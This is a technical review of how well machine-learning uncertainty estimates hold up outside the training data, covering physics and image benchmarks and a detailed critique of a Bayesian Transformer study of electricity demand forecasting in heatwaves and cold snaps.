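In the best-known early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, deep ensembles and a post-hoc method that rescales confidence using held-out clean pictures. Every method's stated probabilities became less reliable as the damage grew, and good calibration on clean pictures did not predict good calibration on damaged ones. Deep ensembles did best on damaged pictures by most measures. The post-hoc method did well on clean pictures but fell behind on damaged ones. However, it applies the same correction to every picture, so it is closer to a constant-width interval than to the adaptive post-hoc designs.

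*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) tests temperature prediction, among other tasks. The models predict the air temperature at a given place and time from 123 meteorological features, taken from station measurements and weather forecasts. The training data cover tropical, dry and mild climates from September 2018 to early April 2019. The shifted test data cover snow and polar climates from mid-May to early July 2019. The baseline is an ensemble of ten models built from decision trees, and each model outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's root mean squared error was 1.52°C in the climates seen in training and 2.37°C in the unseen ones.

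Disagreement within the ensemble was a fairly good sign of an unfamiliar climate. When one familiar case was compared with one unfamiliar case, disagreement was higher for the unfamiliar one 80% of the time. Total variance, which includes the noise estimate, was higher for the unfamiliar one 66% of the time. But total variance was slightly better at identifying forecasts with large errors. A forecast can be bad because the weather is hard to predict, and disagreement between models doesn't measure that.

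Those results concern rankings, so they do not show whether the stated uncertainty was large enough. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) checked this for the same kind of model in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*. They grouped the forecasts by stated standard deviation and measured the gap between the stated and actual error in each group, as a fraction of the stated error. The gap averaged 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for a single model. An average above 1 means that the actual error in some groups was more than twice the stated error, so even the ensemble was badly overconfident in those groups. Because the figure is an average over groups, it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar climates caused the overconfidence.

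The Shifts data come closer to the demand problem than most tests, but they do not isolate extreme temperatures. Mid-May to early July is late spring and early summer in the northern hemisphere, so many of the temperatures in snow climates probably lie within the training range. The combination of climate, season and weather is new. The baseline also uses decision trees, so its behaviour outside the training range may be weak evidence about neural networks.

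Later experiments use neural networks for regression and compare the networks' uncertainty with the size of their errors. Several come from physics, where a formula or a slow, accurate simulation gives the right answer even far from the training data. Nobody can compute the true electricity demand at 42°C this way. These experiments therefore have good control over how far the test inputs are from the training data, but none of them withholds a range of temperatures from an electricity demand forecaster.

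### Epistemic uncertainty that rises too little

Engineers who simulate the average flow of air or water need a *turbulence closure*, a model of how the eddies they leave out affect the flow. In *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026) trained a Kolmogorov–Arnold network to predict how unevenly turbulent stress acts in different directions. This type of network learns a curve for each connection between units, where an ordinary network learns a single weight. The researchers gave the curves' coefficients independent normal distributions, as in a variational layer, and added a second output that estimates the noise.

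In the familiar test, the network was trained on flows over hills of four slopes and tested on a fifth slope within that range. In the unfamiliar test, it was trained on flows over hills and a flat plate and tested on two shapes absent from training, a curved step and a channel that narrows and widens.

| Measure | Familiar shape | New shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error | 0.046 | 0.116 |
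| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Average gap between nominal and actual coverage | 7 percentage points | 32 points |
| Ranking error (0 is perfect) | 0.115 | 0.665 |

The last row compares the error that remains after discarding the forecasts with the highest stated uncertainty first with the error that would remain after discarding the worst forecasts first. On the new shapes, the network's stated uncertainty was therefore a much poorer guide to which forecasts were bad, and it was also too low on average.

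The epistemic part of the uncertainty increased, especially where the new flow differed most from the training flows. The average total uncertainty did not increase, so the noise estimate was presumably lower on the new shapes. A network learns to estimate noise from the inputs, so outside the training data this estimate is also an extrapolation. A fall in the noise estimate can cancel a rise in the epistemic part, and an operator who sees only the final interval gets no warning.

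The typical error was 1.1 times the average stated standard deviation on the familiar shape and 2.9 times on the new shapes. If the errors were normally distributed and the stated standard deviation were constant, a 90% interval would cover only about 43% of outcomes on the new shapes.

An error of this kind would reduce coverage less in demand forecasting, because part of the prediction interval's width comes from noise. In the example of a PJM-sized grid, the correct standard deviations in a heatwave are 3 GW for epistemic uncertainty and 2 GW for noise. If a model's epistemic estimate is 1 GW instead of 3, its intervals still cover 69% of heatwave outcomes. Without any noise, the same underestimate would reduce coverage to 42%.

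Eidi and colleagues suspect that the independent distributions are part of the cause, as in the straight-line example. They suggest ensembles, less restrictive distributions and more varied training data as remedies, but leave a comparison to future work.

The network did better in a second application, the wakes behind wind turbines. Eidi and colleagues trained it on one array of six turbines and tested it on two others, one with different spacing and one with a staggered layout. It explained 87% and 85% of the variance in the main correction it had to predict. They then ran the flow simulation many times with different draws from the posterior and added random noise of the predicted size. The resulting band contained the reference wind speeds over much of the area swept by the rotors, but they do not regard this as an independent test of calibration. The network's inputs also came from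 the accurate reference simulation, which would not exist for a new wind farm.

The network explained only about 40% to 70% of the variance when trained on a single turbine and tested on the arrays, and the gap between nominal and actual coverage was 11 to 14 percentage points. Data from a single turbine contain no examples of one wake running into another. The network's uncertainty was thus more useful when the new case recombined familiar effects than when it contained an effect absent from training. By analogy, a heatwave in an unusual month may be easier for a demand model than one hot enough to push air conditioners to full capacity.

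Post-hoc intervals have the same difficulty. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a simple one-dimensional curve with a Gaussian process, a network with conformal intervals, a variational Bayesian network and a *repulsive ensemble*, whose training includes a term that pushes the members' predictions apart. All four had close to nominal coverage within the training range, but clearly wrong coverage once the test included points outside it. This is one toy problem with one configuration of each method, and they note that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better in mild extrapolation. But the result does not support the idea that a Bayesian network keeps its coverage when a conformal one does not.

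A companion example used a classifier whose training data had a square removed from the middle. Samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior closely, separated the uncertainty due to missing data from that due to overlapping classes. The variational network was also uncertain inside the empty square, but this uncertainty was classified as noise. Total uncertainty can therefore be high in an unfamiliar region even when the epistemic part is not. This might not matter to an operator, but it would mislead a researcher who removes the epistemic part to see what it contributes.

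### Four methods on a problem without noise

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained models to reproduce a known formula with two inputs and three outputs. The data contain no noise, so every error comes from the model. A boundary in the formula divides the inputs into two regions, A and B. The researchers trained each model on region A alone and then on region B alone, and examined its errors and uncertainty in both regions.

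The table gives the typical error and a miscalibration score, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst possible). For scale, the deep ensemble's typical error was about 0.0005 when the training data covered both regions.

| Method | Error, trained on A | Miscalibration, trained on A | Error, trained on B | Miscalibration, trained on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.29 |
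| Deep ensemble, 40 networks | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.11 | 0.082 | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.49 | 0.059 | 0.44 |

For models trained on region A, every method's uncertainty rose in the missing region and broadly followed the error. The ensemble and the variational network were still overconfident there, while the Gaussian process's estimates were more cautious. The Gaussian process was the most accurate method but had a poor miscalibration score. The score penalises intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow, and Grogan and colleagues think the Gaussian process's intervals were probably too wide where its errors were small.

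In the most informative experiment, which trained on region B, the largest errors did not occur at the inputs farthest from the training data. Only the ensemble's disagreement followed the pattern of the errors. Every other method's uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, so it was not highest where the errors were largest. Deep ensembles clearly succeeded here, and the result is a reason for caution about the distance-aware designs described earlier.

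However, the ensemble was overconfident just beyond the edge of the training data. This matters for a grid because a new temperature record usually exceeds the old one by a degree or two, so record-breaking days tend to fall in this range.

Dropout did worst, with a spread close to zero at some inputs where its errors were large. This is probably partly because Grogan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1%. At that rate, more than nine runs in ten switch off no units in a network with a few dozen hidden units. In the one-weight model, the same rate gives a spread of about 3% of the output, compared with 33% at the 10% rate that Debnath and Mia use. The result is weak evidence against dropout at higher rates, but it shows that the user's choice of rate can determine the interval's width.

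The comparison also depends on chance. The variational network's error was lower than the ensemble's in one case and twice as high in the other. Grogan and colleagues attribute the lower error partly to a lucky starting point, so readers should treat the ranking of methods in any single test of this kind with some caution.

### Spread that falls while the error grows

A warning that is too weak may still be useful if it gets stronger as conditions become more extreme. In one set of experiments, it did not. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms from their arrangement. The data comprised 4,788 arrangements of graphene, graphite and diamond, with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. They built four kinds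 of ensemble, each with 100 members:

- networks trained on different resamplings of the data
- one network with different units switched off by dropout
- networks with different random starting weights
- copies of one network saved at different times during training

On arrangements like those in training, the average spread was roughly equal to the average error, though the resampled ensemble was often overconfident. Even here, the spread did not rank individual errors very well, and its correlation with the error was generally weak except in the resampled ensemble.

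Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed the simulated crystals by up to 10%, and in some tests 20%, and compared the predicted energies with new quantum-mechanical calculations. As the crystals left the training range, the spread of all four ensembles rose a little at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the correct values lay outside a band of one standard deviation, which should miss only about a third of outcomes. A graph neural network, a more modern design, was also overconfident outside the training range, and in some cases its spread levelled off.

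A demand forecaster that behaved this way might give a wider interval than usual at 38°C and a normal one at 42°C. The operator would get the strongest warning on a moderately unusual day and little or none on the most extreme one. Multiplying all the widths by a constant would not help, because the interval at 38°C would still be wider than the one at 42°C. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the spread can indicate that a model is extrapolating but does not reliably indicate how far.

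The researchers examined whether their activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, caused the spread between the networks' predictions to level off. The function flattens out for large inputs, so very different atomic arrangements could produce nearly the same internal values, and the networks' predictions would then differ little. In graphene squeezed far beyond the training range, the last layer's units were at their limits. But many were also at their limits near the normal spacing, where the model worked well, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A bounded or normalised network might level off in a similar way, which is a plausible risk for Debnath and Mia's transformer. The experiment does not establish whether this would happen at temperatures a grid will actually experience, because the spread fell in crystals under extreme strain.

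Increasing the dropout rate helped for stretched diamond, where it widened the spread, but changed little for compressed diamond. At a rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and finding the errors

In the Shifts data, the best measure for detecting an unfamiliar climate was not the best for finding large errors. Paplhám and colleagues show how general this is by ranking fourteen methods twice, once by how well they detected unfamiliar pictures and once by how well they found pictures with high regret, or avoidable error.

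On a standard set of everyday pictures, the methods' ranking by detection of unfamiliar pictures was almost unrelated to their ranking by regret. The correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar pictures were similar to the training pictures and 0.04 when they were very different. Repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so random variation does not explain the weak relationship. On a task closer to demand forecasting, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the correlations between detection and regret were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. When the output is a number, success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is some evidence that a method can find avoidable errors, but it cannot replace measuring those errors.

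The researchers also compared how well the methods found avoidable errors with how well they found large errors of any kind. On the everyday pictures, the methods ranked almost identically on the two tests (correlation 0.96). Avoidable error made up about 69% of the total there, so a method that found avoidable errors usually found large errors too. On one set of tree pictures, where the avoidable share was only 23%, the correlation was 0.25.

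In the example grid, the epistemic share of total variance covers a similar range, from 20% on an ordinary day to 69% during a heatwave. A test on ordinary days would therefore mostly measure how well a method predicts noise. To test whether it detects the model's avoidable errors, researchers need enough days on which the model is substantially wrong, and those days are the rarest in demand records.

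## The Bayesian Transformer study of electricity demand

Debnath and Mia's March 2026 study tests the claim on real electricity demand, which none of the controlled experiments did. Prediction intervals from their network, the Bayesian Transformer, covered about 90% of outcomes in both heatwaves and cold snaps, while those from an ordinary neural network covered about two thirds. If the reported figures are right, the Bayesian Transformer's intervals probably widened in extreme weather. But the study does not show that epistemic uncertainty widened them, and a post-hoc method came within about one percentage point of the Bayesian Transformer's coverage.

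### From a week of data to an interval

Debnath and Mia used hourly demand from 2015 to 2023 on five grids: PJM, Texas, Germany, France and Great Britain. They trained a separate network for each grid on data through 2020, used 2021 to tune and correct it, and tested it on 2022 and 2023. The stated inputs for each forecast are the previous 168 hours of demand, weather and calendar features, plus the share of renewable generation where available. Most results are for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead.

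Debnath and Mia start with PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a time series into short stretches, here of 16 hours, and learns how they relate to one another. They add Monte Carlo dropout, variational layers and random noise in the attention scores, which set how much the network draws on one stretch when it processes another. Training determines the size of the noise. They describe this as the first use of Bayesian attention in probabilistic load forecasting, although Zhou's *Multi-region Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Graph Bayesian Transformer Network* (2025) had already applied a Bayesian transformer to the task.

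A forecast takes three steps:

1. The network processes the same inputs 100 times, with new random draws each time. Each run outputs seven quantiles of demand for every hour, from the 5% to the 95% quantile.
2. The program pools the runs into one distribution, which combines the noise within each run with the disagreement between runs.
3. A final correction adjusts the quantile levels, based on how often demand fell below each quantile between January and June 2021.

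The pooling in step 2 is essential. Suppose half of the runs give a 90% range of 150 to 156 GW and the other half give 160 to 166 GW. Pooling the distributions gives a range of about 151 to 165 GW. Averaging the ends of the two ranges would give 155 to 161 GW, which is no wider than the range from a single run. Debnath and Mia give a formula that pools the runs, but they do not explain how the program combines the seven quantiles from each run.

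The correction in step 3 uses *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never decreases. Before the correction, demand on PJM fell below the 95% quantile only 93.8% of the time, so the program has to use a level slightly above 95%. The network has no output above 95%, and Debnath and Mia do not explain where the higher value comes from. The correction is post-hoc, which makes the Bayesian Transformer a hybrid of Bayesian and post-hoc methods. It applies the same adjustment to the quantile levels at every hour. At least one competitor, a network with quantile outputs but no Bayesian parts, seems to have had no such correction, since its 95% quantile exceeded demand only 91.2% of the time.

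### Coverage in heatwaves and cold snaps

The study compares the Bayesian Transformer with five other models. Two of them are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that processes a series one step at a time. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, averaged over the five grids, and the average size of the forecast error during heatwaves.

| Model | All test hours | Heatwaves | Cold snaps | Heatwave error (MW) |
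| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 81.1% | 64.7% | 67.2% | 3,241 |
| PatchTST without Bayesian parts | 82.8% | 66.8% | 68.9% | 2,987 |
| LSTM with quantile outputs | 87.3% | 76.3% | 78.1% | 2,634 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 89.0% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 2,318 |
| Conformal intervals on PatchTST | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 2,541 |
| Bayesian Transformer | 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 2,104 |

Debnath and Mia conclude that the Bayesian Transformer widens its intervals in response to unfamiliar weather, which they believe post-hoc methods cannot do. Its coverage falls by less than a point in heatwaves, compared with 16 points for the LSTM. Its intervals on PJM average 4,960 MW, the narrowest of the six models, which they take as evidence that the intervals are not simply wide all the time. The ensemble's intervals average 5,480 MW and the conformal baseline's 6,120 MW. In week-ahead forecasts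 on PJM, the Bayesian Transformer's coverage is still 89.8%, while the ensemble's falls to 83.1% and the LSTM's to 69.2%.

Charts of single events support the explanation. In a 72-hour forecast for Texas, the intervals widen when a heatwave begins at hour 36, and demand stays inside the 90% interval throughout. The LSTM has a fixed band of 2 GW either side of its forecast, which is wrong by 5 GW at hour 48. Another chart separates noise from epistemic uncertainty around the start of a heatwave. The noise stays fairly steady, while the epistemic standard deviation climbs to about 4.5 GW and total uncertainty reaches about 2.5 times its earlier level. Epistemic uncertainty also rises with the temperature's distance from the training data, and rises steeply beyond a distance of about 8°C, which the paper marks as the edge of those data.

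### The conformal and ensemble baselines

The LSTM's poor coverage is weak evidence about Bayesian methods, because Debnath and Mia trained it to output a single number and do not explain how they built its 90% interval. The conformal baseline is a much better test of the claim about post-hoc intervals, and the Bayesian Transformer beat it by only 0.9 points in heatwaves and 1.0 in cold snaps. The study gives no standard errors for these differences. With perhaps 15 events per grid, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

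It is also unclear which conformal method the study used as a baseline. Debnath and Mia call it CQR, whose intervals vary with the inputs because the underlying model outputs quantiles. But they describe it as split conformal prediction around PatchTST's single-number forecast, and they write elsewhere that its intervals have a fixed width.

Fixed-width intervals would be unlikely to achieve 88.7% coverage in heatwaves. The baseline's average error was 1,634 MW on PJM over the whole test, and 2,541 MW across the five grids in heatwaves. PJM is by far the largest of the five and probably has the largest errors, so heatwaves probably increased errors by at least 56%. If errors are normally distributed, a fixed-width interval that covers 90% of ordinary hours would then cover about 71% of heatwave hours.

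The errors also suggest that the baseline was a quantile model. Split conformal prediction doesn't change the central forecast, so a baseline that used it should have had the same errors as PatchTST without Bayesian parts. But the baseline's average error in heatwaves was 446 MW smaller.

Both readings undermine the claim. If the baseline was true CQR, a post-hoc method reacted to extreme weather almost as well as the Bayesian one. If the baseline's intervals had a fixed width, they covered 88.7% of heatwave hours without widening, so the Bayesian Transformer's 89.6% is not evidence that its own intervals widened.

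The deep ensemble was probably a weaker baseline than it needed to be. Debnath and Mia trained its five networks to output single numbers and used those numbers as the predictive distribution. If actual demand behaved like a sixth forecast from the same ensemble, it would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it would fall between the lowest and highest of the five forecasts in four cases out of six, or 67% of the time. Real ensembles usually do worse, because each network forecasts average demand and leaves out the noise. The reported coverage on PJM is 89.2%, so Debnath and Mia probably took another step that they do not describe, such as adding a noise estimate. A fairer comparison would use five networks with quantile outputs and the same isotonic correction as the Bayesian Transformer.

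The Bayesian Transformer's advantage in accuracy is larger. Its errors during heatwaves were 17% smaller than the conformal baseline's, and its intervals on PJM were 19% narrower on average. An operator would value both, but a forecaster could keep the gain in accuracy while putting conformal intervals around the Bayesian Transformer's central forecast.

Debnath and Mia define their width figures for 80% intervals but report coverage for 90% intervals. If the errors were normally distributed with the reported root mean squared error of 2,143 MW, a fixed-width interval would be about 5,500 MW wide at 80% and 7,050 MW wide at 90%. The reported width of 4,960 MW is plausible for an 80% interval but surprisingly narrow for a 90% one. The study apparently never gives the width of the 90% intervals whose coverage it reports.

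### Whether epistemic uncertainty did the widening

There is some indirect evidence that the intervals widened during heatwaves. The Bayesian Transformer's average error was 1,573 MW on PJM and 2,104 MW in heatwaves across the grids, so heatwaves probably increased its errors by at least a third. A fixed-width interval would then have covered about 78% of heatwave hours instead of the actual 89.6%. However, the widening could have come entirely from quantile outputs trained on past heatwaves rather than from epistemic uncertainty.

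No table gives interval widths during heatwaves or cold snaps. The only related figure is in the text, which puts the 90% quantile in PJM heatwaves at an average of 8.3% above the median forecast, compared with 5.1% implied by errors in normal conditions. These percentages do not fit the other results. Debnath and Mia put PJM's mean summer demand at about 118 GW, and 8.3% of that is 9.8 GW. But the average distance from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile is 4.96 GW, so the 90% quantile is usually only about 2.5 GW above the median. If errors in PJM heatwaves average a few gigawatts, a 90% quantile 9.8 GW above the median is much too high, because demand would almost never exceed it.

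The chart of one heatwave has a similar problem. If all the uncertainty before the heatwave was noise, the figures of 4.5 GW and 2.5 times imply that the total standard deviation rises from 2.0 to 4.9 GW. The half-width of a 90% interval would grow from 3.2 to 8.1 GW, and epistemic uncertainty would account for 84% of the variance at the peak. But if heatwave errors average 2.1 GW, as in the table, an interval of ±8.1 GW would cover more than 99% of outcomes. The chart shows the most uncertain hour of one event on an unnamed grid, so it may be accurate for that hour, but it can't be typical of the events in the table.

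Debnath and Mia also say that epistemic uncertainty grows exponentially beyond the training data. That would be surprising for this kind of network. A plain ReLU network's uncertainty eventually grows in proportion to distance from the training data, and layer normalisation may prevent even that growth.

They also added the components one at a time and measured each version on PJM.

| Version | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (MW) |
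| --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST alone | 83.1% | not given |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 87.4% | 5,820 |
| With variational layers added | 88.9% | 5,490 |
| With noisy attention added | 89.8% | 5,180 |
| With quantile outputs added | 89.9% | 5,040 |
| With isotonic correction added | 90.4% | 4,960 |

Each component improved coverage, and dropout helped the most. But the results are for the whole test period, in which more than 90% of the hours are ordinary, so they don't show which component matters in a heatwave.

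The table also conflicts with the chart. Before Debnath and Mia added the quantile outputs, the network had no separate estimate of noise, so the whole interval apparently came from the spread between runs. Those intervals had 89.8% coverage. Adding the noise estimate raised coverage by 0.1 points and made the intervals slightly narrower. On these figures, the spread between runs accounts for nearly all the uncertainty on ordinary days, whereas in the chart noise dominates until the heatwave starts.

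The dropout rate may explain the conflict, because tuning it for the best CRPS favours a spread as large as the total error, including the noise. The uncertainty that Debnath and Mia label epistemic would then be partly noise, even on familiar days.

The study didn't test PatchTST with quantile outputs and the isotonic correction, but without the Bayesian parts, on the same heatwaves. Its closest comparison is the LSTM with quantile outputs, which covered 76.3% of heatwave hours. Rescaling the LSTM's intervals to 90% coverage over the whole test would raise this to about 80%. The remaining 10-point gap to the Bayesian model could come from the better architecture, the Bayesian components or both. Even if all its numbers are correct, the study can't attribute the widening to epistemic uncertainty without the missing test.

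### How unfamiliar the events were

Debnath and Mia define a heatwave as at least three consecutive days with maximum temperatures above the 95th percentile for the calendar month. For cold snaps, they use minimum temperatures below the 5th percentile. They calculate both thresholds from the full 2015–2023 record.

Most of these heatwave days probably had precedents in the training data. With six training years and two test years, the hottest day for any given calendar month has a one in four chance of falling in the test years if the climate is steady. Each grid would therefore set a new high in about three of the twelve calendar months during the test, and somewhat more with warming. On most of the other heatwave days, the network had training examples from the same month that were at least as hot.

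The thresholds vary by month, so some "heatwaves" are mild spells in winter. Three unusually warm days in January would count, although they reduce heating demand and put little strain on the grid. Debnath and Mia do not report how many events fell in summer or group coverage by distance from the training data, so coverage could be poor on the few record-breaking days even if the average is high.

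Debnath and Mia's data cleaning may also have removed some real extremes. They treat any hourly demand more than three standard deviations from the median of the surrounding week as an outlier, then fill gaps of up to six hours by interpolation. They state that this preserves real extremes. It probably does for long heatwaves, because several days of high demand also raise the week's standard deviation, but a sharp peak on a single evening is more likely to be removed.

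Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, use a similar filter for the opposite purpose. They count an hour as an extreme event when demand is far from the median for the surrounding month.

The filter could have had only a limited effect on measured coverage. After filtering, at most 0.4 (presumably per cent) of the data was missing, or about 70 hours in a two-year test. Even if all 70 were misses among a grid's 1,400 extreme hours, true coverage would be about 85% instead of 90%. That is close to a worst case, and the other models used the same cleaned data.

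### Weather the network should not have known

In the Texas chart, the intervals widen at hour 36, just as the heat arrives. The stated inputs end when the forecast begins, so they contain no information about the weather at hour 36. Debnath and Mia trained their networks for horizons of 24, 48 and 168 hours, so the 72-hour chart may consist of three daily forecasts joined together. Even then, the forecast covering hour 36 would begin at hour 24, still 12 hours before the heat.

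The most likely explanation is that the network also received the weather observed during the forecast period. Debnath and Mia hint at this when they list as a limitation that real operation would require weather forecasts instead of observed weather. If so, every model in the study in effect had a perfect weather forecast. The comparison between them could still be fair, but coverage on a real grid would probably be lower, because temperature forecasts are sometimes wrong.

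If the network really had only past inputs, its intervals could change in response to a heatwave only after hot hours had entered the 168-hour window, so the forecast for the first hot day would give little or no warning.

### Winter Storm Uri

The study's most striking figures come from Winter Storm Uri, the freeze that hit Texas in February 2021. The Bayesian Transformer's prediction intervals covered 88.9% of outcomes during the storm, and the LSTM's covered 58.3%. Debnath and Mia call Uri the most extreme cold event in the test data, but their test data start in January 2022. According to their schedule, the storm falls in the six months they used to fit the isotonic correction and decide when to stop training. They also date the storm to 2016 in one passage.

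The overlap means Uri was not a test on unseen data. It probably doesn't explain the 30-point gap between the models, since the networks did not learn their weights from the storm and one week in 26 has limited influence on the correction.

A more serious problem is that recorded consumption during the storm understated demand. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the US federal energy regulator, reports that the Texas grid operator disconnected customers for nearly three consecutive days, cutting 20,000 MW at the worst point. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) adds that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days. Consumption in those hours depended on the available supply, so a perfect forecast of demand would have looked 20,000 MW too high at the worst point.

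If Debnath and Mia counted the storm as three days, 88.9% coverage means the intervals missed in only 8 of 72 hours. The network might have achieved this by using the reduced consumption of the preceding hours as input, which would be adapting to the blackouts rather than recognising unfamiliar cold. Unless Debnath and Mia used an estimate of what demand would have been without the blackouts, the Uri figures are not evidence about demand forecasts.

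The test period included a suitable cold event, Winter Storm Elliott, but Debnath and Mia give no separate result for it. The storm struck mainly the eastern US, where PJM operates, in December 2022. About 91 GW of generation was unexpectedly offline at the time, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

### Errors in the reporting

Some mistakes in the study may not affect its results. Debnath and Mia name the data platform of ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, as their source for British demand up to the end of 2023. But the platform stopped publishing British data on 15 June 2021, according to a notice quoted in De Felice's *UK data is leaving the ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (2021). Elexon, the company that had supplied the data, gives an earlier end date of 1 January 2021 in *EU legislation directly impacting on the BSC*. *Wattnet* (2026), a study of the footprint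 of electricity supply, took its British generation data from Elexon because the platform had none.

Debnath and Mia may have used Elexon's data too and named the wrong source, in which case the British results could be sound. If they used only the platform, they had no British test data.

Several of the published numbers are also inconsistent. On PJM, demand fell below the Bayesian Transformer's 95% quantile 95.1% of the time and below its 5% quantile 5.0% of the time. The 90% interval must therefore have covered 90.1% of outcomes, but the main results list 90.4%. The other three models with published quantile figures have mismatches of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Mismatches of this size matter little for the Bayesian Transformer's 25-point lead over the LSTM, but they matter more for its lead over the conformal baseline, which is only about one point.

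The parameter counts are much further off. An LSTM with two layers of 256 units has about 0.8 million parameters, but the study lists 18.4 million. Giving every weight in the six variational blocks its own standard deviation should add about 12.6 million parameters to PatchTST, but the study lists an increase of only 2.2 million, roughly enough for one block. Either the counts are wrong or the models differ from their descriptions. Some citations also lead to unrelated work. The one for PJM's demand data, for example, leads to a paper on forecasting with wavelets.

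If the underlying results are sound, a corrected version could fix such errors without new experiments, but the missing non-Bayesian comparison would still have to be run. The number of errors is still a reason to trust the main table less, because nobody outside the study can check it without the code.

### Code and follow-up

Debnath and Mia wrote that they planned to release the code and the trained models for all five grids. Other researchers could use these to measure the interval widths during each heatwave, turn off the randomness and recalibrate, and check whether the network received future weather.

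The April 2026 follow-up by Abubakkar and colleagues leaves these questions open. It forecasts Texas demand one hour ahead with a new pair of networks and gives no prediction intervals. The average error was 1.18% over 2024 and 2025, and 2.07% for 142 extreme events. This time, the paper correctly places Winter Storm Uri in the training data.

The new method builds knowledge of how demand responds to temperature directly into training. It penalises forecasts that stray too far from a curve made of two parabolas, one for cold weather and one for hot, and also penalises implausibly large changes from one hour to the next. Together, these penalties reduced the root mean squared error in extreme events by 14.7%. The hot-weather parabola gets steeper as the temperature rises, so it could push forecasts too high once demand from air conditioning levels off.

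Abubakkar and colleagues cite the original study as demonstrating calibrated uncertainty, but leave conformal and Bayesian intervals for their own model to future work. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it.

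## Other tests on electricity demand and prices

Other studies of past data neither confirm nor refute Debnath and Mia's result, because none of those below reports both the coverage and the width of a Bayesian forecaster's intervals in extreme weather. Several report only the size of the forecast errors. But they do address a source of error that Debnath and Mia's test probably left out, namely errors in the weather forecasts that grid operators have to rely on. In one of the studies, on British electricity prices, correcting average coverage barely improved coverage of extremes.

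### Errors in the weather forecast

If the temperature forecast for a hot day is 2°C too low, the demand forecast will be too low, even if the demand model's parameters are exactly right. This error comes from the weather input, not from epistemic uncertainty about the demand model or noise in demand. A network trained on observed weather can't learn to allow for it, because its training data contain no temperature forecast errors.

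The size of the error depends on how steeply demand rises with temperature. For Texas, Abubakkar and colleagues use the following curve above 18.5°C, with demand in megawatts:

$$D(T) = 52.4\,T^2 - 864.5\,T + 35{,}523.9$$

The slope of the warm-weather demand curve is $104.8\,T - 864.5$ MW per degree, which is 1.2 GW per degree at 20°C and 2.8 GW per degree at 35°C. A 1°C temperature error therefore changes the demand estimate more than twice as much at 35°C as at 20°C. The cold-weather curve is also steep, at 2.5 GW per degree at −10°C.

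If the temperature error has standard deviation $\sigma_T$ and is independent of the other errors, it adds a third term to the variance of demand:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \text{aleatoric} + \text{epistemic} + D'(T)^2\,\sigma_T^2$$

Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 1°C, the noise in demand has a standard deviation of 2 GW, and there is no epistemic uncertainty. The half-width of a 90% interval should be 3.9 GW at 20°C and 5.7 GW at 35°C. In the earlier example of a PJM-sized grid, disagreement between models widened the interval by a similar amount, from 3.7 to 5.9 GW. So a forecaster may need much wider intervals in a heatwave even if the demand model is perfect. If demand levels off in extreme heat, the slope falls and temperature errors widen the interval less.

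*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) measured how much errors in temperature inputs reduce the accuracy of load forecasts. It compared networks trained on a single grid's data with *time series foundation models*, which are pre-trained on large collections of series from many fields. The models received the next day's actual temperatures with varying amounts of random noise added. At noise level 1, the noise is as large as the errors of a simple statistical model of temperature.

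The clearest results are for an anonymous North American utility, because temperature was the only future weather input. The table shows the average percentage error for Chronos-2, a foundation model fine-tuned on the utility's data, and TimesNet, a network trained only on that data.

| Temperature for the next day | Chronos-2 | TimesNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Exact | 1.99% | 2.24% |
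| Noise level 0.5 | 2.21% | 2.32% |
| Noise level 1 | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| Noise level 5 | 5.62% | 5.33% |

At noise level 1, Chronos-2 lost most of the benefit of having the next day's temperature. At level 5, both models did much worse than with no temperature data. Kaljevic and colleagues added the noise only when forecasting, so the models could not learn to rely less on temperature.

The noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas a real heatwave can be hotter than forecast all afternoon. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) uses a more realistic design for district heating, with archived temperature forecasts for Munich. Kaljevic and colleagues report only point errors, averaged over the whole test year, so their benchmark doesn't show whether any model widens its intervals when the weather is hard to forecast.

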